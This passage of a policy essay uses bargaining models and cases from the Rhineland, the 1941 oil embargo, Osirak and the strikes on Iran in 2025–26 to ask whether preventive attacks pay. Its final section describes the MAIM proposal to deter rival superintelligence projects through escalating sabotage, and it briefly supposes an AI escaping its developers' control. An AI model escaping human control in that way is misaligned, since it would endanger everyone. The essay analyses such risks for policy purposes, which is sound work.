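The rising state could try to buy peace by conceding the whole prize today, which gives the declining state 1. In the second period, the declining state could expect only 0.3 − *c* from a war, so the rising state has no need to offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth

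1 + 0.3 − *c* = 1.3 − *c*.

War now is better by 0.3, even though the rising state has given up everything it has to give today.

Both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state also promised the declining state 0.6 in the second period. The declining state would get 1.6 without the losses of a war, and the rising state would keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.4 − *c* it could expect from fighting now. But when the second period came, the rising state could demand 0.7 + *c* instead, because the declining state would rather accept what was left than fight.

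The danger comes from the size and speed of the change. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, peace would be worth 1.6 − *c*, the same as war. A rising state can therefore benefit from limiting its own growth or handing over some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. Early restraint could work the same way if a rival could see that the leader was holding back.

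When *c* is no more than 0.3, the cost of war doesn't affect whether the declining state prefers war to peace, because a costlier war also weakens the threat on which its later share depends. Above 0.3, the state has no credible threat in the second period, so peace is worth exactly 1 to it, and it prefers war only if *c* is less than 0.6.

This version also assumes that the rising state later demands as much as it can get. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead considers the most that a rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could secure by fighting. In the second period it could secure 0.7 − *c*, so it could promise the declining state 0.3 + *c*. Peace is then worth 1.3 + *c* to the declining state, which does better by going to war only if each side's losses from fighting (*c*) are below 0.15.

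Powell also considers states that bargain indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a share *d* of the prize, preventive war pays when the chance of victory shifts by more than

*d* / (1 − *d*).

If war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, a declining state gains from attacking early only if waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. This is a strong argument against preventive war between states that can destroy each other's cities, unless the attacker believes it can prevent retaliation.

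The models also assume that victory permanently solves the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting does this, unless one state destroys the other. A defeated rival may recover and begin to rise again. An attack that delayed the rival's rise by only a year or two would be worth much less than the model's 1.6.

Powell shows that rulers may choose a war that is bad for their country because victory would help them stay in power. Suppose a country would keep half of a disputed territory in peace. A war would give it an even chance of winning all or none of the territory but would destroy 20 per cent of the territory's value, so the country's expected share would fall from 50 to 40 per cent of the original value. Its rulers receive 80 per cent of the country's share if they stay in office and 20 per cent if they lose it. They have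 an even chance of staying in office in peacetime and are certain to stay after a victory. Their expected share therefore rises from 25 per cent of the original value in peace to 32 per cent in war. Leaders who want to concentrate power at home may thus have a private reason to confront a rival abroad.

### When the rise is only a possibility

Governments rarely know that a rival will become stronger. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 with probability *q*, and otherwise stay at 0.8. If the rival concedes everything today, peace is worth

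1 + *q* × 0.3 + (1 − *q*) × 0.8 − *c* = 1.8 − 0.5*q* − *c*.

War now is still worth 1.6 − *c*, so it pays only when *q* exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the declining state would win now with probability *p* and after its rival's rise with probability *r*, war pays when

*q* > (1 − *p*) / (*p* − *r*).

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning after the rival's rise | War pays if the probability of the rise exceeds |
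|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 17% |
| 95% | 30% | 8% |

The table implies that a state almost sure to win today can justify an attack on much weaker evidence than a less certain state could. Very strong states are therefore the most likely to attack a rival that was never going to become dangerous.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, add that a rival's rise is often a choice, because most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. In their two-period example, a state that began arming openly would provoke a war it had only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

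Secrecy makes this kind of deterrence much less reliable. A state that can hide its investment may hope to shift the balance of power before its adversary can react. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq because they believed it was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but they found no stockpiles.

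AI falls somewhere between these two situations, since data centres are much easier to see than the work their chips are doing.

### The Rhineland, 1936

On 7 March 1936 Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and Belgium. Two treaties barred German forces from the area. While it had no German troops, the French army could march towards Germany's industrial heartland if Hitler attacked one of France's allies in eastern Europe. Once German troops fortified the area, such an advance would be much harder. Conceding the zone would therefore weaken Britain and France's ability to resist Hitler's next demand.

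France looked strong enough to drive the Germans out. Germany had sent roughly 20,000 soldiers, supported by police units, and only about 3,000 of them went far beyond the Rhine. But French generals put the German force at nearly 300,000, partly by counting paramilitary and labour units. They told ministers that France had no force ready for a quick advance and would have to mobilise on a large scale. An election was a few weeks away, and the French government didn't want to act without Britain, where many people thought Hitler was only moving troops within his own country. The two governments protested but took no further action.

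Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain appeased Hitler mainly to delay war until it had rearmed. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect appeasement to prevent an eventual war. They thought the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour, and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the 1930s. The usual explanation is instead that these leaders misjudged Hitler.

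Given those beliefs, waiting made sense. If the numbers in the two-period model are reversed, so that Britain and France would win with probability 0.3 now and 0.8 later, war now is worth 0.6 − *c*. Waiting is worth 0.8 − *c*, even if Germany takes the whole prize in the meantime.

Powell puts more weight on British uncertainty about what Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's most senior official, accepted that this might be the start of an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to that conclusion. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. By then Britain was more certain about Hitler's aims, which made war more likely. These accounts may be compatible, because they may describe different officials or the same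 officials in different years, and because a government can prepare for a war that it still hopes to avoid.

Rearmament did help Britain. The prototype of its Spitfire fighter first flew two days before German troops entered the Rhineland. By the summer of 1940, Britain had the modern fighters it needed to hold off the German air force and the radar network it needed to direct them. But Germany also used the time to fortify its western border, take over Austria and Czechoslovakia, and equip some of its divisions with Czech tanks. France, whose army had probably been stronger than Germany's in 1936, fell in six weeks in 1940.

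It is much less clear that early action would have prevented the war. Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. That humiliation might have led his generals to remove him, or it might have rallied Germans behind him and left him to try again two years later. France had already occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect war reparations. German workers went on strike, Britain and the United States disapproved, and the French left in 1925. According to the political scientist Scott Silverstone, British leaders in 1936 feared a similar result, in which military action succeeded but left Britain's security problem unsolved and created an unstable order that few people considered legitimate.

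### The oil embargo, 1941

The United States acted earlier and more forcefully against Japan. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, using oil bought mostly from American companies. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States.

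Roosevelt apparently intended to release enough of the frozen funds for Japan to keep buying some oil, but the officials who ran the freeze released none. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off their trade with Japan. By the time Roosevelt learned in September how complete the embargo had become, lifting it would have looked like weakness.

Roosevelt wanted to restrain Japan without a war in the Pacific because he considered Germany the greater danger. He knew the risk, since Navy planners had warned days earlier that an embargo would probably provoke a Japanese attack on Malaya and the Dutch East Indies and might draw the United States into war.

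Japan's navy chief, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years in peacetime, or eighteen months in a war. Because the United States was building a much larger fleet, Japanese planners also expected their navy's strength to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. Japan's leaders weren't confident of winning a long war, but they were sure their chances would be worse in a year.

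A state that expects its position to collapse can reasonably choose a war it will probably lose. Suppose Japan would have won with probability 0.3 in 1941 and 0.05 later, and that fighting destroyed very little. In the two-period model, war in 1941 would be worth about 0.6 to Japan, and war later about 0.05. Japan would then fight unless the United States immediately offered more than about 0.55. The real offers were far apart. In November, Japan proposed to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, while the United States asked it to leave all of Indochina and China. On 7 December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Malaya. By 1945, the war had killed about three million Japanese and many more people in the countries Japan had invaded.

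The embargo was one of several causes. Japan already had plans to expand southwards, and its army would not give up its conquests in China. Continued American oil sales would have fuelled Japan's war there. But the embargo gave Japan a deadline and turned its slow decline into a rapid one. The American government had created the kind of sudden shift in power that, in Fearon's and Powell's models, makes a preventive attack attractive to the declining state, in this case Japan.

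The oil embargo on Japan is a worrying but inexact comparison for limits on chip exports. Japan's ships and aircraft would have stopped moving without oil, but China's existing chips keep working when the United States refuses to sell it new ones. China's armed forces also do not depend on monthly chip deliveries. A ban on chips slows the buyer's growth, which gives it a weaker reason to attack than Japan had. That reason would become stronger if the buyer came to believe that a short delay in AI would leave it permanently behind.

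### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

After 1945 the United States alone had atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this advantage "a wasting asset" in a 1988 article of that name, because it would lose value as Soviet power grew. He found that many more American officers and officials took preventive war seriously in the early atomic age than later generations assumed.

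The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made one of the best-known proposals for confronting a rival early. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, which it resisted in the talks over the Baruch Plan. He expected the Soviet government to give way. In a 1959 interview he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

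Russell's proposal was more limited than an immediate attack, but it had a serious commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its best chance of protecting itself in return for an American promise not to exploit its weakness later, and it might have preferred to fight.

The United States was also less able to win such a war than its nuclear monopoly suggests. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. In the model, preventive war is attractive because victory settles who gets the prize, and the United States could not expect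 such a victory.

Many American leaders also rejected preventive war on moral grounds. President Harry Truman said in 1950 that it was a weapon of dictators, not of free, democratic countries. Shortly before that, his navy secretary had said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his remarks.

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. If the government had waited to act until what it expected to be the last year of its monopoly, it would have been too late.

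The peace that followed was better than supporters of preventive war had feared. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons but couldn't use them to dictate terms to the United States, which could retaliate. In the model, the declining state's share falls with its chance of winning a war. Nuclear deterrence largely broke that link for the two superpowers, although it did nothing for people in eastern Europe living under Soviet control.

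Waiting turned out far better than a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, which would have killed millions of people to avert a war that never happened. That outcome depended partly on luck, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war. The case also offers little reassurance about a technology that might let the leading state keep weaker rivals from ever catching up. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly within about four years, so Truman's restraint was never tested under a permanent imbalance.

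### Which rivals people remember

The Rhineland case has influenced later policy much more than the other two. A review of Silverstone's book *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq* in The American Conservative describes how American writers such as William Kristol and Max Boot learned from the 1930s that a government must deal with threats early, by force if necessary. That lesson depends on the assumption that the Second World War was avoidable, and on a single rival who turned out to be as dangerous as the most pessimistic observers feared.

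People remember such failures because they ended in disaster, but have little reason to remember a feared rival that never became dangerous. Britain built a chain of coastal forts in the 1860s because it feared a French invasion that never came. In 1991 the American book *The Coming War with Japan* predicted a second Pacific war, just as Japan's long economic boom was ending. Other rivals overtook a state without doing it great harm. Britain gave way to the United States in a dispute over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and two decades later the Americans fought on its side.

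The distortion can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose 100 rivals look threatening and 10 of them become dangerous. If people remember 90 per cent of the dangerous rivals but only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they remember nine dangerous rivals and four or five harmless ones. About two thirds of the rivals they remember became dangerous. That share is well above the 40 per cent at which war becomes worthwhile in the model, but the true share is only 10 per cent.

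In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counts 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Even a list this long can't show how often a feared rise happens, because Allison chose the cases in hindsight and left out rivals whose rise stopped before they threatened anyone. A better test would be to take all the warnings that governments received at the time and check how many came true.

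The historical record can also understate the benefits of acting early. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and nobody can know whether Carthage would have threatened Rome again. If a threat of preventive war works as Debs and Monteiro describe, the rival never starts to arm, and there may be no crisis for historians to record.

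## What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes early?

Nuclear programmes offer the best evidence of what preventive attacks achieve, because inspectors and former weapons scientists have sometimes revealed years later how far a country had got. The attackers could only guess at this at the time.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Most countries that enrich uranium spin it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. The difference matters to an attacker because a reactor is one large building that takes years to replace, while a government can put centrifuges in a tunnel or divide them among several sites.

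### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak (or Osiraq), a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. According to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israeli leaders had first tried to delay Iraq's nuclear development through diplomatic pressure.

Iraq was probably many years from a bomb. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter used evidence from Iraqi scientists to argue that the Osiraq reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), an opinion piece based partly on Reiter's work, estimates that Iraq would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough plutonium for one bomb. French technicians worked at the site,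 international inspectors visited regularly, and Iraq had not begun to build a weapon that would use the plutonium.

Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor seems to have brought about the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on several new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert programme that had not existed before. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. By a widely quoted estimate, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Such round figures are suspect, but the programme clearly became much larger.

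The strike did not end Iraq's nuclear programme. UN inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how extensive the programme was and how close it had come to a bomb, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Some defenders of the strike overstate its effect. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, quotes the view that it halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever.

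A better defence is that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that it forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, and the new programme was also grossly inefficient. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war that followed gave inspectors the chance to dismantle the programme. The delay was valuable if Saddam would have started a weapons programme even without the strike. He had invaded Iran in 1980, so he had other reasons to want a bomb.

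But that defence depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody could have planned in 1981. Without the invasion, Iraq would probably have continued a secret programme that foreign intelligence agencies had largely missed, instead of running a reactor where French technicians worked.

### Syria's reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another.

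Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor's design, had far fewer nuclear scientists of its own than Iraq, and had no known enrichment programme as an alternative. Because the reactor was secret, President Bashar al-Assad could deny that Israel had hit anything important. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which spared him the humiliation that might have pushed him to retaliate or rebuild.

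The result looks like a lasting success, but Syria's civil war began in 2011, only three and a half years after the attack, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site. A government fighting for survival could hardly have started a new reactor there, even if it still wanted one.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed their speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010.

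The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. If production had fallen in proportion and Iran had never replaced the machines, a year's enrichment would have taken about a month and a half longer. American officials reportedly claimed a delay of 18 months to two years.

The IAEA's counts from the time support the lower figure. The number of centrifuges in use fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, then recovered to about 4,800 by November 2010. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing, from about 1,800 kilograms in late 2009 to about 3,200 a year later. Iran might have expanded the plant faster without the sabotage, so the total delay was probably more than a few weeks, but two years seems implausible.

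Sabotage had the advantage of killing nobody and not starting a war. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the Natanz enrichment site, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level so far.

### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

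By June 2025 Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been in 1981. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 per cent. With a little more enrichment, Iran's stock would have been enough for ten bombs. But before the attacks the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran*.

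Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The table shows what the attacks destroyed and what they left behind or made harder to see.

| | Before the attacks | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Three known to be operating | One destroyed, two at least badly damaged; inspectors don't know where a fourth is |
| Knowledge | Decades of experience | Israel killed at least 14 scientists, by its own count; most of the expertise probably survives |
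| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, almost all of it verified | Unverified; about half probably in tunnels at Isfahan |
| Inspections | Almost daily, but none of the centrifuge workshops since February 2021 | Only the Bushehr power station |
| American estimate of time needed for a bomb | Three to six months | Nine months to a year, as of May 2026 |

The damage to buildings and machines was severe. The attacks completely destroyed one Iranian enrichment plant, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials have admitted that Iran stopped enriching uranium as a result. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition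 (2026).

Knowledge is much harder to destroy. Grossi has called the strikes "devastating" and said they delayed Iran considerably, but added that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild what it has lost.

Most of the enriched uranium seems to have survived too. Four days before the first attack, a satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. The containers probably held enriched uranium, and Grossi thinks it is still there, according to The Korea Herald's *Grossi* (2026). The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the tunnels hold a little more than 200 kilograms by his estimate and appear to be the only target that escaped serious damage.

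Grossi can only estimate because Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors under a law its president signed in July 2025. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled it in November. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites in between, but none of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to look inside, but Iran refused.

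The strikes on Iran directly caused the loss of the near-daily inspections described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Those inspections were the best way to notice if Iran started to make a bomb. Some gaps in the inspectors' knowledge are older. Iran had shut them out of its centrifuge workshops more than four years before the strikes, so it may have built centrifuges that nobody has counted.

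### The second war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two countries also hit Natanz again, and in March a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors need, was severely damaged. But the American attacks focused on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry.

After two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear bomb, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). Few large nuclear targets were left that could be safely destroyed by bombing. Delaying Iran much further would probably require removing or destroying its enriched uranium.

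The unchanged estimate can also count in favour of the 2025 strikes. In May 2026, American analysts still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, so they had seen no progress in the ten months since the first war. The estimate describes how long Iran would need if it decided to build one, and nobody outside Iran knows whether it has decided to. Seventeen months after the strikes, Iran has not tested a bomb. That could be because it can't, because it fears another attack, or because it never intended to build one.

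The second war did harm well beyond Iran. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. The war had killed 23 American service members by late November, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). The sides agreed to a truce in April, but American strikes had resumed by July. American intelligence analysts did not expect those strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

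Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found that Iran has done more building work in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres from Natanz. The Pentagon has been testing weapons that might reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). Trump said on 26 November that the complex would be his first target if he resumed bombing, but that his government had seen no real activity there. Satellite pictures can't show whether the complex contains centrifuges.

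In December 2025, six months after the first strikes, Iran began building another large complex inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. According to Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026), it could serve several military purposes, and nobody has shown that it is connected to nuclear work.

The fourth enrichment plant is the clearest example of the problem. Iran declared it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April that the strikes had apparently missed it.

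Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any council action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says it will readmit inspectors to the damaged sites only after a permanent end to the war. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover, since both wars began soon after IAEA findings about Iran. A government that expects to be attacked after an inspector's report has little reason to admit inspectors, whether or not the accusation is fair.

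### Iraq in 2003: a war over a programme that had ended

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly over a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors destroyed Iraq's enrichment equipment and removed its weapons-usable uranium. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

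American intelligence agencies had little direct information about those four years. In October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb before the end of the decade. One of their main pieces of evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme.

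One reason for this mistake was that analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before 1991, so they did not trust a lack of evidence in 2002. Saddam added to their suspicion by obstructing inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons.

The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops. American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Containment had kept Iraq from getting a bomb right up to the invasion, although the invading governments did not know this. In an article on the lessons for Iran, Braut-Hegghammer writes that containment "crumbled" between 1991 and 2003, which is certainly true of support for sanctions but not of containment's effect on the nuclear programme.

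### North Korea in 1994: an attack considered and rejected

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have separated enough for one or two. The Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the site. North Korea had thousands of artillery guns within range of Seoul, and American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers.

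Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and the two governments reached an agreement by October. North Korea froze the reactor and stopped building two much larger ones. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and help with two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.

The freeze lasted until the end of 2002, when the agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

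The agreement held plutonium production down for eight years without a war, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. Critics cite the test as proof that the agreement failed, and in the end it did. Its main weakness was that the fuel rods stayed in the country. Bombing Yongbyon could have stopped the reactor, but any plutonium North Korea had already separated and hidden would probably have survived, as Iran's enriched uranium seems to have done.

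### What predicts an attack, and does it cause delay?

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys more than a dozen attacks and near-attacks since 1941. Many of the actual attacks took place when the two sides were already at war, such as the Allied raids on German heavy-water production in Norway.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. They found that a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if it had recently fought the other country, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies diverged widely. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is unlikely to explain that association. Other researchers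 later reran the code on the same data and got the same figures, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the result on new cases.

Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states accept substantial consequences when they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. But North Korea's artillery seems to have done much to deter an attack in 1994, so the general pattern may have important exceptions.

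It is harder to tell whether attacks delay a programme. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines that question, but there are so few cases that one or two can change the answer. Governments also choose their targets, which can bias the record. Bombing looks more effective than it would be elsewhere if they attack only when they expect to succeed, and less effective if they attack the most determined rivals, who would have worked hardest anyway.

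The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, finds that attacks may temporarily halt a programme but don't always achieve what the attacker wants. It warns that attacks can drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, and that a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts.

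### How much delay makes up for a stronger motive?

A strike that delays a bomb can still leave the attacker worse off if it makes the target more determined. Suppose a state would build a bomb with probability *p* if left alone and would need *T* years. An attack adds a delay of *D* years but raises the probability to *p*′. Over the next *H* years, the attack reduces the expected time that the state has a bomb only if

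*D* > (*H* − *T*) × (1 − *p* / *p*′).

Suppose a state needs two years to build a bomb, and an attack on its programme is judged over ten years. If the attack raises the probability that the state builds a bomb from 30 to 60 per cent, it must cause a delay of more than four years to be worthwhile, even before counting deaths. If it raises the probability from 80 to 90 per cent, a delay of about 11 months is enough.

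By this measure, Osirak looks like a poor target if Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme, and a better target if Saddam was going to start a programme anyway. The 2025 strikes delayed Iran by about six months, by the American estimate, which is too little even in the second example. An attacker can extend the delay by striking again, as Israel and the United States did, but only while it can find and reach the new sites. Grossi has said it "cannot be excluded" that the war has convinced some factions in Iran's government that they need a bomb.

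The most consistent response to an attack is concealment. Iraq turned to secret enrichment, and Iran has shut out inspectors while it builds inside mountains. To keep a programme from recovering, an attacker therefore has to know more about it after the strike than before, but it usually knows less. Iraq after 1991 was the exception because it had lost a war and had to accept inspectors, who found and destroyed much that the bombers had missed.

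Attacks seem most likely to work if the programme depends on one large facility and foreign help, and the target has not yet made material that it can hide. Syria in 2007 fits this description well. It also helps if the target's leader can stay quiet without losing face. Iran in 2025, by contrast, had several sites, experienced engineers and hundreds of kilograms of uranium that fit on a few trucks.

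Striking sooner doesn't by itself improve an attacker's chances. In 1981 Israel struck before Iraq had any plutonium to hide, but also before there was good evidence that it was trying to build a bomb. By 2025 Iran was clearly close to having the material for a bomb, but that material was by then hard to destroy from the air.

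## Can the threat of sabotage hold back a rival's AI?

Attacks on nuclear programmes often delayed them, but also pushed the work into secrecy. Some strategists hope that the threat of an attack would be enough to hold back a rival's AI, without anyone having to carry one out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

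### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the prediction that governments would disable a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence, which means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, and other governments could accept neither outcome. A government that expects its project to be disabled has much less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because their AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage.

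"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a standoff maintained by threats of sabotage is better than a voluntary moratorium, because states would secretly break a moratorium. The paper also argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China could see it by satellite and would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

The threat takes the form of a ladder, on which each step does more damage and carries more risk than the one before.

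| Step | What the state does | Effect on the rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the developer's staff and sites | None directly |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly interferes with training or steals the model | A delay that may look like an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts data centres or their power supply | A delay until the owner repairs the damage |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or power stations | Loss of chips and buildings |
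| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Larger losses, and possibly war |

Several measures would keep a small incident from turning into a war. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so they needed missiles less. They would also let rivals inspect their sites, so nobody attacked a data centre that only served customers. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site was obeying the rules without revealing anything else about it.

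States would also agree not to bury or fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to hold until states can agree on something safer, and do not expect it to last for decades.

### What deterrence needs

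A threat of sabotage can hold back a rival only if several conditions are met:

- The rival can recognise the red line.
- The threatening state can detect a violation in time.
- It can do lasting damage.
- The rival believes that it would really attack.
- The rival also believes that holding back will keep it safe.

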